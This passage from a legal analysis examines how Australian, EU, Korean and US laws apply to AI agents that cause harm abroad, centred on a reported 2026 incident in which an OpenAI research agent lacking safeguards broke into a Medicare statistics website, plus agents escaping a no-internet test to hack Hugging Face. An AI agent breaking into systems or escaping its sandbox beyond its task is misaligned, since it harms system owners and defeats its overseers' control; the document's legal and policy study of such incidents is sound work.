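American law handles this awkwardly because it applies an easier state-of-mind test to the more remote harm. For direct sales to the United States, *Hartford Fire* still requires that the companies meant to affect the country, which the government may struggle to prove if the managers didn't know what the agents were doing. But if the solvent went to a factory in Vietnam and only raised the price of paint in Oregon, foreseeability would be enough, provided the effect was also direct and substantial. A court could avoid this mismatch by holding that the manufacturers meant to charge Americans whatever price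 their agents set, which is true in a limited sense. The EU's implementation test doesn't have this problem because it depends on where the sales took place.

A bigger obstacle is that the main rules against cartels require some kind of agreement or coordination. Two programs that merely adapt to each other's prices may not meet that requirement, and jurisdiction is of no use without a violation. Mukherjee and Chang include an algorithmic cartel among their case studies, and their approach would let a court examine what the pricing systems were designed to achieve.

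If courts treated learned coordination as a conspiracy, jurisdiction could expand greatly. Carver (2018), in *Rethinking Conspiracy Jurisdiction in Light of Stream of Commerce*, reports that some American courts hear cases against defendants from outside the state based solely on what their co-conspirators did there. Suppose the Turkish manufacturer sold only in Asia, where its agent learned to match the Korean one, and the Korean manufacturer then charged the same high price in Tennessee. A Tennessee court might claim jurisdiction over the Turkish company as a member of the conspiracy. Human conspirators have at least decided to work with someone who may do business elsewhere, but the Turkish company would be answering for a market that neither its managers nor its software had entered. Courts should therefore require proof that a person knew about the coordination before applying this rule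 to pricing agents.

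## What happened when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website?

In both the Medicare breach and the dentist's case, an AI agent entered a foreign computer during an ordinary errand. The Medicare breach is simpler in one way, because OpenAI had built the model, was running the agent and had set the task, so Australia doesn't have to work out which of several companies to blame. OpenAI also admitted the breach and apologised. Even so, no charge against the company was publicly known in early December 2026, and jurisdiction isn't the main legal obstacle to bringing one.

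### The breach

On 23 November 2026, Australia's minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, sets out a timeline based on them.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Between about four and five in the morning on Friday 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, runs this website, which researchers mostly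 use to look up aggregated figures.

The agent got in without an account or password by exploiting a weakness in the site's public interface. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

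Most of the public information about the breach comes from OpenAI, the company responsible for it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written to it. An Australian prosecutor would need OpenAI's records to prove what the agent did, and might have to ask the American authorities for help getting them.

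### From discovery to announcement

OpenAI took almost two months to notice the breach. In July its agents attacked several platforms during capability tests, and the company began to review what its models had been doing. By 12 August its security team had found the Medicare incident while searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then waited four weeks before telling Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and accepted that this was a mistake.

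At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, began testing the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent the email. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did.

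Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He described it in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. The government then thought the agent might have compromised three other official systems. By the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

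The government ordered its own agencies to review the incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and worked badly when there was no attacker with a motive. Australian criminal law is similarly ill-suited to incidents without a malicious attacker.

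### Other intrusions in 2026

The Medicare breach was one of several by AI agents. The best-known involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI agents were working on a test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that the agents found a way online, concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution, and hacked it. Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems three times. It told the Australian parliament that it had looked for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none.

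By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents involving its agents. Kwon told the committee that the company knew of no Australian cases beyond those already public, but was still searching. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of records with AI models.

### The territorial link

The obvious charge is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, cited this offence as the relevant example in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), but declined to say whether anyone had committed it. Section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, Australia's main federal criminal statute, sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intentionally caused unauthorised access to, or modification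 of, restricted data and knew that it was unauthorised.

Data is "restricted" if an access control system on the computer protects it. The site provided statistics to visitors, but something normally stopped them from reading its program files. A court would probably count that as access control, however poorly it worked. OpenAI could dispute that the files were restricted, because the agent went in through a public page and never had to get past a password, but the argument would be weak.

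The Code limits the geographical reach of computer crimes through a rule called "extended geographical jurisdiction", in section 15.1. This covers conduct in Australia, and conduct anywhere by Australian citizens and companies. It also covers conduct by foreigners entirely outside Australia if a result of that conduct occurs wholly or partly in Australia. If the Medicare server was in Australia, as seems likely, the access to its data was such a result.

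This rule is much easier to satisfy than the effects tests used against cartels. The result doesn't have to be substantial, direct or foreseeable, and the defendant doesn't have to have aimed at Australia or even thought about it. In the hospital chain example, Uruguay's losses were too small for the antitrust tests, but with a law like Australia's, it could prosecute over the break-in at any one of its ten wholesalers.

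The Code's broad jurisdiction is easier to justify for computer break-ins because they resemble firing a rifle across a border, and almost every country prohibits them.

Parliament added two safeguards for foreigners, but neither would help OpenAI much. The first is a defence for someone who acted wholly in a foreign country where no corresponding offence exists. That defence would fail if OpenAI ran the agent in the United States, since federal and Californian law both make unauthorised access to computers a crime. The second requires the written consent of the Attorney-General, a government minister, for a prosecution over conduct wholly in a foreign country. This statutory form of comity lets the government consider its relations with the United States before a case goes ahead.

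The two safeguards may not apply at all. Under section 16.2, a person who sends an electronic communication from abroad to a point in Australia, or causes one to be sent, is treated as having acted partly in Australia. The agent's instructions to the Medicare server fit that description well. If OpenAI caused the agent to send them, OpenAI's conduct did not happen "wholly" abroad. A careful prosecutor would still ask for the Attorney-General's consent.

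### The problem of fault

Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind" because they have no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. The prosecution would have to prove that a person or a company was at fault, even though the operator had neither directed nor foreseen what the agent did.

The physical part of the offence can probably be established. The Code attributes to a company what its employees, agents and officers do within their authority. Here "agent" means a person who acts for the company, so software doesn't count. But a person also causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. The staff who started OpenAI's agent, connected it to the internet and left out the usual safeguards arguably contributed enough to meet that test.

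Intention is much harder to prove. Under the Code, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. OpenAI's staff wanted information on medical spending. They may have known that an agent without safeguards might break into something, but taking a known and unjustified risk is recklessness, which is not enough for this offence. The prosecution would also have to show that they knew the access was unauthorised, and on 19 June nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the access.

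Turkey had an easier case against the officer of the *Lotus* than Australia would have against OpenAI, because manslaughter can be based on negligence. Australia's case would be much stronger if carelessness were enough to establish liability for the breach.

The Code does have unusually broad rules for companies. Section 12.3 attributes intention or knowledge to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly" authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this by showing what the board or a senior manager did, or by relying on the company's culture, which the Code defines to include its attitudes, policies, rules and practices. To rely on culture, the prosecutor must show either that it directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance with that law.

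The second of these gives the prosecution its best chance. OpenAI ran an agent without normal safeguards on other people's websites and didn't notice for almost two months that it had broken into one. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that calling the behavior "misaligned" was slightly disingenuous, since "the models are programmed to overcome obstacles." If she is right, a prosecutor could argue that a company that rewards persistence in its models and does little to train them to respect access controls has a culture that leads to break-ins.

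OpenAI would answer that it searched billions of runs for misbehavior, reported what it found, and apologised, which a company that tolerated hacking would be unlikely to do. It could add that the breach came before the July attacks, when it had less reason to expect a breach. Both points are good, but they would be much weaker if an OpenAI agent did the same thing in 2027 and the company had changed little.

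The wording of section 12.3 is also a problem. It applies to a company that permitted "the commission of the offence", but if no human intended the access, it isn't clear that there was an offence to permit. On one reading, the culture provisions exist for cases where the organisation is at fault but no individual is guilty, so a culture that leads to break-ins supplies the missing intention. On the other, they were written for companies whose employees knowingly break the law while managers ignore it. Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, so there is little case law to settle the question. The first reading seems closer to their purpose, but a court might well hesitate to convict a company of intending something that none of its staff expected.

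### Rules against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which bans blaming an AI system's autonomy in civil cases, took effect in January 2026. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, seemed to want something similar when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

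However, a rule like AB 316 would do little to help an Australian prosecutor. It removes a defence, and OpenAI doesn't need a defence until the prosecution has proved intention and knowledge. The company could point out, without mentioning the agent's autonomy, that there is no evidence that anyone meant to enter the Medicare site.

The rule is more useful in a negligence claim, where the claimant only has to show that the company's carelessness caused the loss. Services Australia could in principle bring such a claim in California, where OpenAI is based and the courts clearly have jurisdiction over it. If the court applied Californian law, OpenAI could not blame the agent. But the damages would be small, perhaps the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the site, so a government would probably have little reason to sue.

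Applying the computer-access ruling against Perplexity would settle the physical part of the Australian offence by treating the agent's access as the company's own. It would help less with intention and knowledge, which were easy to show in Perplexity's case because the company meant its shopping agent to visit Amazon and the visits continued after Amazon's letter. OpenAI had received no such letter from Services Australia and had no apparent wish to be inside its server. The ruling also has limited authority even in the United States, because it was a preliminary order made before any trial, and Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

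In both cases a company deployed an agent on the internet and the agent entered a computer without the owner's permission. The cases differ in what people at the company knew beforehand. A government that wants to be in Amazon's position next time could formally notify AI developers that their agents may not go beyond the public pages of its websites. A notice wouldn't prove that a company intended a later break-in, but it would make it harder for the company to claim that it hadn't considered the possibility.

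### Should Australia prosecute?

Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that OpenAI's officers should be accountable. He thought OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet. McKay thought letting the incident go unchallenged would "set a poor social precedent", since more such attacks are likely.

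Walsh is right that OpenAI supervised the agent poorly, but disconnecting an agent isn't always simple. In the Hugging Face case, the agents got internet access they were not supposed to have. An agent doing online research also needs some internet access. The better criticism is that OpenAI let an agent with fewer safeguards than its public models access live websites and did not monitor what it did there.

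The strongest argument for prosecuting is that it would test whether the culture provisions cover this kind of harm. If they do, the government already has a powerful tool against careless developers, and if they don't, parliament should find out soon. A prosecution would also show that self-reporting doesn't give developers immunity.

However, Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI reported it, and a company that expects to be charged has a reason to keep quiet or to search its records less thoroughly. The harm was also slight. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the hack "relatively minor" but unacceptable.

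The likely penalty is another reason for doubt. Australia's general sentencing rules convert a maximum prison term into a maximum fine for a company. For this offence, the maximum fine is roughly A$200,000 per count, less than OpenAI was spending each day reviewing its records. Individual officers could in theory go to prison, but only if they personally had the required intention and knowledge or were knowingly involved in someone else's offence. There is no sign that any officer met either condition.

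A prosecution under the existing offence looks like a mistake. The government would probably lose after a long dispute over evidence held in another country. AI companies would cite the acquittal as proof that the criminal law does not cover what their agents do on their own. The fine from a conviction would deter nobody, although the conviction would be a useful precedent.

### What Australia plans instead

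The government seems to have reached a similar view, although it hasn't said so clearly. In September Albanese promised that there would "obviously be legal consequences", and the inquiry into the breach was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Services Australia would not say whether it would go to the police. When reporters asked Albanese on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. But the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia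 AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). No police referral was publicly known in early December.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is for officials to consider reforming the criminal law, with two suggested changes that they could adopt together or separately. The first is criminal penalties for very serious breaches of AI regulation. The second is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

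Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been liable if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that managers wanted the bribe or knew about it.

Applied to AI, such an offence would remove the need to find someone at OpenAI who intended the break-in, which is the hard part of the Medicare case. A court would instead ask what safeguards the agent had, who was monitoring it, and how quickly the company could have stopped it. The agent's autonomy would no longer help the defence and might count against it, because a company that knows its agents behave unpredictably can reasonably be expected to take more precautions.

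However, the suggested wording covers only the company that develops the model, while deployers usually decide which sites an agent can visit and what it may do there. In the dentist's case, the American developer would have to defend its precautions, but the Irish deployer would not. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, which may be why the review did not focus on the distinction. Parliament could easily close this gap by also covering companies that run agents.

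The offence should also make the harm in Australia one of its elements, so that the Code's existing rule on results covers foreign companies. A failure to take precautions, if it has a location at all, happens at the company's offices in San Francisco. If the law punished only that failure, a foreign developer could argue that nothing it was charged with took place in Australia or had a result there.

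The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, including mandatory safety standards and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It is considering duties to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of models, and notify the government quickly when an agent misbehaves. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

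The review also recommends encouraging foreign AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, in order to "maximise leverage" over them. The recommendation reflects the fact that companies with staff and property in the country are easier to regulate. Albanese has said that the standards will apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They may not cover a developer that sells nothing there, even if one of its agents breaks into an Australian server. The criminal law would still apply to that developer, but Australia would have far less leverage over it.

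## Which foreign AI companies do today's safety laws claim to cover?

The EU, South Korea and California have AI safety laws in force, those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and Australia has yet to introduce its legislation. The enacted laws require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. Most of those duties begin before anyone is hurt, so a legislature can't justify applying them to a foreign company by pointing to harm at home. Most of these laws therefore rely on some business link, usually a sale.

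### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts most of its duties on "providers". A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Article 2 covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots) on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing it on the market means first supplying it there in the course of business, whether for payment or free. The Act also covers deployers located in the EU, and foreign providers and deployers of an AI system if its output "is used in the Union".

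In the dentist's case, the Act would cover both companies even though the agent did its damage in Brazil. The Irish deployer is in the EU, and the American developer put its model on the EU market when it supplied the Irish company. But the Brazilian wholesaler would gain little, because the developer's strictest duties concern "systemic risks at Union level" and the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

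The rule about output is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running their systems elsewhere. Suppose a Spanish bank sends loan applications to a firm in India, which scores them with its own AI system. The Indian firm has sold no software in Europe, but the bank uses its output in Spain. The Act's preamble describes this rule more narrowly than Article 2 does, as covering output *intended* for use in the EU.

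A break-in fits this rule badly. If an agent run from Canada corrupts a hospital's database in Lyon, the output harms the hospital, but nobody in Lyon uses it. A regulator could reply that the Act defines outputs as things that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so the agent's commands are outputs that take effect in France. A court would probably find this argument contrived, especially given the preamble.

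*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the output trigger as covering general-purpose models as well as AI systems, but the trigger's text in Article 2 names only systems. The duties aimed at the most powerful AI apply to models, so a foreign developer that has not put its model on the EU market seems to escape those duties, even if someone in Europe uses the output of a system built on it.

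A company covered by the Act may still have few duties. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components of regulated products and systems for use in education or the courts. A purchasing agent is normally neither. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the list of covered companies in Article 2 did not change.

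The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so presents systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to property.

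A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it enters the market. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years, answers regulators' requests, and must resign and inform the regulator if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they present systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 22* contains a similar requirement for foreign providers of high-risk systems. The requirement's reach is limited because a company that never enters the EU market does not have to appoint a representative.

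### Testing before release

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Without this exclusion, a university lab would have to follow the Act while still finding out whether an idea worked. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which plainly includes testing an agent on the live internet.

The Act defines real-world testing narrowly, though, as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. A developer that let an agent browse the web to see how capable it was would argue that it wasn't checking conformity with European law. Even if the regulator won this argument and the exclusion didn't apply, it would still have to show that one of the triggers in Article 2 was met, and an American company doesn't sell an agent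 in Europe by testing it in California.

If the test agent instead runs on a model already on the EU market, the developer owes the duties for that model, including a duty to assess systemic risks from its "development" and "use" as well as from its sale. The preamble excuses a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An internal agent that exposed patients' records in Lyon would affect their rights. The EU therefore has a reasonable argument for covering an internal agent built on a released model, but a much weaker one if the model was never released.

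### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the only one of the five laws with an explicit effects test. Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the domestic market or users in Korea. The effect doesn't have to be substantial, direct or foreseeable, so the wording is as broad as almost any in antitrust law.

Korean courts have already interpreted similar wording in the country's competition law, which also covers conduct abroad that affects the domestic market. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Korea applied that law to airlines that had agreed on fuel surcharges for cargo, but held that an effect counts only if it is direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable, the same three criteria as in the American Act of 1982. If the court read the AI Basic Act the same way, the difficulties that agents create for foreseeability and directness would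 apply there too.

The Act's definitions narrow its reach further. A "user" is someone who receives an AI product or service, so a clinic in Busan hacked by a stranger's AI agent is not a user. Its lawyers would have to argue that the hack affected the Korean market, which is a hard case to make for one clinic. The duties also fall on AI businesses, which are companies that develop AI and provide it to others or that offer products based on it. A laboratory that has never provided anything to anyone may not be an AI business, however large the effect in Korea.

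The Act works much like a market-entry rule for large foreign companies. A company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it crosses one of several thresholds, such as an average of a million daily users there. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must manage risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents, though the Act itself sets no deadline for reporting them. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

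### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents that involve certain kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight.

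The laws differ in the connection they require between a developer and the state. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, require none. Read literally, they cover a company in Shenzhen that trained a large enough model and never dealt with anyone in California. Courts would almost certainly read them more narrowly, because California's courts presume that a state statute doesn't apply to events outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it should.

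New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This test applies to each model separately, so if a company sells one model in New York and keeps a stronger one in its laboratory in Texas, the law covers only the first. It could cover the second if an employee in Manhattan helped to run it.

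Illinois uses almost the same phrase but puts it in a different place. In the senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the words "in whole or in part in this State" appear in the section requiring large developers to register. The sections on risk plans and incident reports have no such limit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats the phrase as a condition of the whole Act. That is the safer reading, because the other would let Illinois demand reports about models that have nothing to do with Illinois, as long as the company did some business there.

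Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, and therefore practically every major frontier developer in the world. That is probably right for a company that offers paid accounts in Chicago. It is less certain for one that only posts a model's weights online for anyone to download, because a state attorney general suing that developer would still have to satisfy the American rules on targeting.

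The reporting deadlines look strict. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and in Illinois the period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

But very few events count as critical safety incidents. An event qualifies only if stolen model weights or a loss of control leads to injury or death, a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm, or the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach apparently met none of these conditions. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia, almost twice California's limit, but the limit did not apply. An identical breach in 2027 would probably go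 unreported in Illinois and New York too.

The definitions have no geographical limit, so a death in Lyon would count. The developer would normally report it to an emergency agency in California or Illinois, not to anyone in France. The 24-hour rule is more promising for foreign victims, because in both states it requires disclosure to whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which does not exclude a French authority.

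### How far can an American state go?

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states and with foreign countries. Courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even where Congress has not acted. Some lawyers thought this also barred states from passing any law whose practical effect was to control business outside their borders. If they had been right, SB 53 would have been at serious risk of being struck down, since a developer in Texas or London cannot easily write a separate safety plan for California.

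In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court found no general rule against state laws that change how companies behave in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat a lot of pork but produce very little, so farmers in other states bore nearly all the cost of compliance. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina. All nine justices rejected the general rule because a great many ordinary state laws have such effects. The earlier cases that seemed to support it had involved states favoring their own businesses over outsiders.

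If a state can ban the sale of pork from badly treated pigs, it can probably also ban a company from offering an AI model without a published safety plan, even if the company does all its training and testing abroad. The pork producers also argued that the law's burden on trade outweighed its benefits, but they lost on that point by a narrower margin, and the justices disagreed about why. A similar challenge to the AI laws looks weak, because publishing a plan costs a company with $500 million in revenue far less, relative to its size, than rebuilding barns costs a farmer.

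*Ross* does not help a state regulate companies with no connection to it. The Court distinguished the pork law from an Illinois law it had struck down in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which let state officials block a takeover bid for a company even if none of its shareholders lived in Illinois. The Court said that law directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. Applying SB 53 to the company in Shenzhen would be the same mistake. New York's requirement that someone develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in the state seems well designed to avoid it.

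Foreign developers also have an argument that the pork producers didn't. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Court stopped California from taxing Japanese shipping containers, partly because the tax could prevent the United States from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade. A Chinese developer might argue that three states with different AI rules also prevent this. The argument would be much stronger if the federal government supported it, and the Justice Department is under a December 2025 executive order to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they interfere with trade between states.

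### An agent that nobody sold

The triggers in the five laws fall into four groups.

| Trigger | Where it appears | An agent that never left its developer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Market entry | EU; New York and Illinois ("deploy"); in practice, South Korea's representative rule | Outside the law, unless it runs on a model already on the market |
| Use of output | EU, for AI systems only | Probably outside, because a victim doesn't use the output |
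| Effects | South Korea | Possibly inside, if the company already provides AI to others |
| Place of business | EU deployers; New York and Illinois ("develop" or "operate"); California in practice | Inside in the American states, but the EU's testing exclusion may apply |

Suppose a laboratory in Toronto has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and released nothing. During a test, an agent built on the model gets onto the internet and wrecks the appointment systems of hospitals in Lyon, Busan and Chicago. The laboratory has sold nothing in the EU, and nobody there uses its output. It may not count as an AI business under South Korean law. It has no connection with California or New York. Illinois could argue that the model "operated" partly in Chicago because the agent ran commands on a computer there, but the model was running in Canada. Probably none of the five laws required the laboratory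 to take precautions.

California's law easily covers a San Francisco laboratory with a popular chatbot, like OpenAI. The American laws do better than the European one on the internal use of models. In California, a large developer's published plan must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. Illinois has a similar rule. These duties apply whether or not the developer ever releases the model.

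So the Lyon hospital's best protection against an unreleased American agent may be SB 53, a California statute that the hospital cannot enforce. This protection works only while the leading developers are in places with such laws. France can't stop California from repealing SB 53, or the next large laboratory from opening in a country with no safety law.

The gap is partly deliberate. Lawmakers exclude testing because they want companies to find problems before release, and a developer that had to satisfy five governments before each experiment might run fewer experiments. That reasoning is sound for tests inside a closed system, but it doesn't justify excluding an agent that can log in to a hospital's computers. The hospital faces the same risk from a test as from a finished product, and probably a greater one if the developer has switched off the usual safeguards.

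### Do tools chosen while running defeat these laws?

An agent can pick its own tools during a task, such as a translation service, a database or another company's agent, and any of them may be in another country. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies this use of external tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Donnelly, in *The EU AI Act Bends for Agentic AI*, credits a commentator named Jones with the term "agentic tool sovereignty" for the problem. Jones argues that the AI Act's compliance framework is "structurally inadequate" for agents that call on third-party tools across borders without being told to. Donnelly disagrees, writing in the post's full title that the Act "need not break".

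Jones's argument fails as a claim about which companies the Act covers. Coverage under Article 2 depends on who put the system or model on the market, where the deployer is, and where people use the output, not on where the tools are. If the dentist's agent uses a service in Vietnam to translate a Brazilian price list, the Irish deployer is still in Ireland and the American developer has still sold its model in the EU. The tools' location doesn't matter under the American state laws either, because their coverage depends on the model's training and the developer's business.

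An agent's choice of tools may even extend the Act too far. If the Vietnamese translation service uses AI, the dentist in Portugal is now using its output. On a literal reading of Article 2, the service is then a foreign provider whose output is used in the Union, because an agent unknown to its operators chose it. The preamble's reference to *intended* use would probably exclude the service.

Jones's argument is stronger on what covered companies must do. For high-risk systems, the Act requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of tools used in the system. A provider cannot sign one in advance with a supplier that its agent finds only during a task. The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. It is unclear whether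 an agent makes such a change when it starts using an unfamiliar tool in the middle of a task. In a related criticism, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is distinct. They say these assumptions become "brittle" when the system acts on its own.

These problems have partial solutions. A provider can have a whole class of tools assessed at the start and block the agent from using any others. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a systemic risk, and that developers of such models must consider how agents will use them. That duty puts some responsibility on a company that can test for dangerous tool use before release, but it applies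 only to the most powerful models. The written-agreement rule also still needs rewriting for agents.

### Duties before harm, effects after it

The effects test is easiest to apply after the damage has occurred. Once the hospital in Lyon has lost its records, a French court can see where the effect occurred and how large it was. But a safety duty has to apply months earlier, when the developer decides whether to connect the agent to the internet. At that point, the effect is only a possibility, in France as in every other country.

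Suppose careless testing carries a 2 percent chance each year of an accident costing $5 billion, in one of 50 countries that are equally likely to suffer it. Each country's expected loss is $2 million a year, which few courts would call a substantial effect. After the accident, one country has lost $5 billion and the other 49 have lost nothing. The harmed country now has an overwhelming claim to jurisdiction, but it is too late to require precautions.

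International law doesn't rule out relying on likely effects, as the EU did when it blocked the merger in *Gencor*. But a merger regulator can examine two named companies and a known market, and estimate the effect on prices. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of whether an agent under test will damage a computer in France or Peru. If a small chance of serious harm were enough for jurisdiction, every country could regulate every frontier laboratory, and no laboratory could follow that many sets of rules.

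Basing jurisdiction on market entry avoids the problem because a sale happens at a known time and place, and a seller that dislikes the rules can stay out of the market. For most of the last few years, market entry was also a reasonable substitute for effects, since an AI system could do little harm in a country where nobody used it. Agents have weakened that link between where a system is used and where it can do harm. Laws that depend on a sale still cover the large developers, which sell almost everywhere, but tend to cover only their products and not their experiments.

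Most of the safety laws don't clearly cover a foreign company's internal agent. Australia's computer crime law can, but it requires proof of intent, which the safety laws don't. The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia's review suggested would cover internal agents without requiring proof of intent, although a country could use it only after harm had occurred there. The offence would give companies a reason to be careful everywhere, but no foreign regulator could inspect their precautions in advance.

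## What happens when several countries claim the same agent?

Suppose the hospital chain's purchasing agent has corrupted order databases in 60 countries. Mexico demands the agent's complete logs from the Irish company that deployed it. Japan orders the company to delete the agent, and Ireland orders it to preserve the agent as evidence. Each state has a recognised ground for jurisdiction, since the harm happened in Mexico and Japan and the company is Irish. International law allows all three to apply their laws but has no rule for deciding which should prevail.

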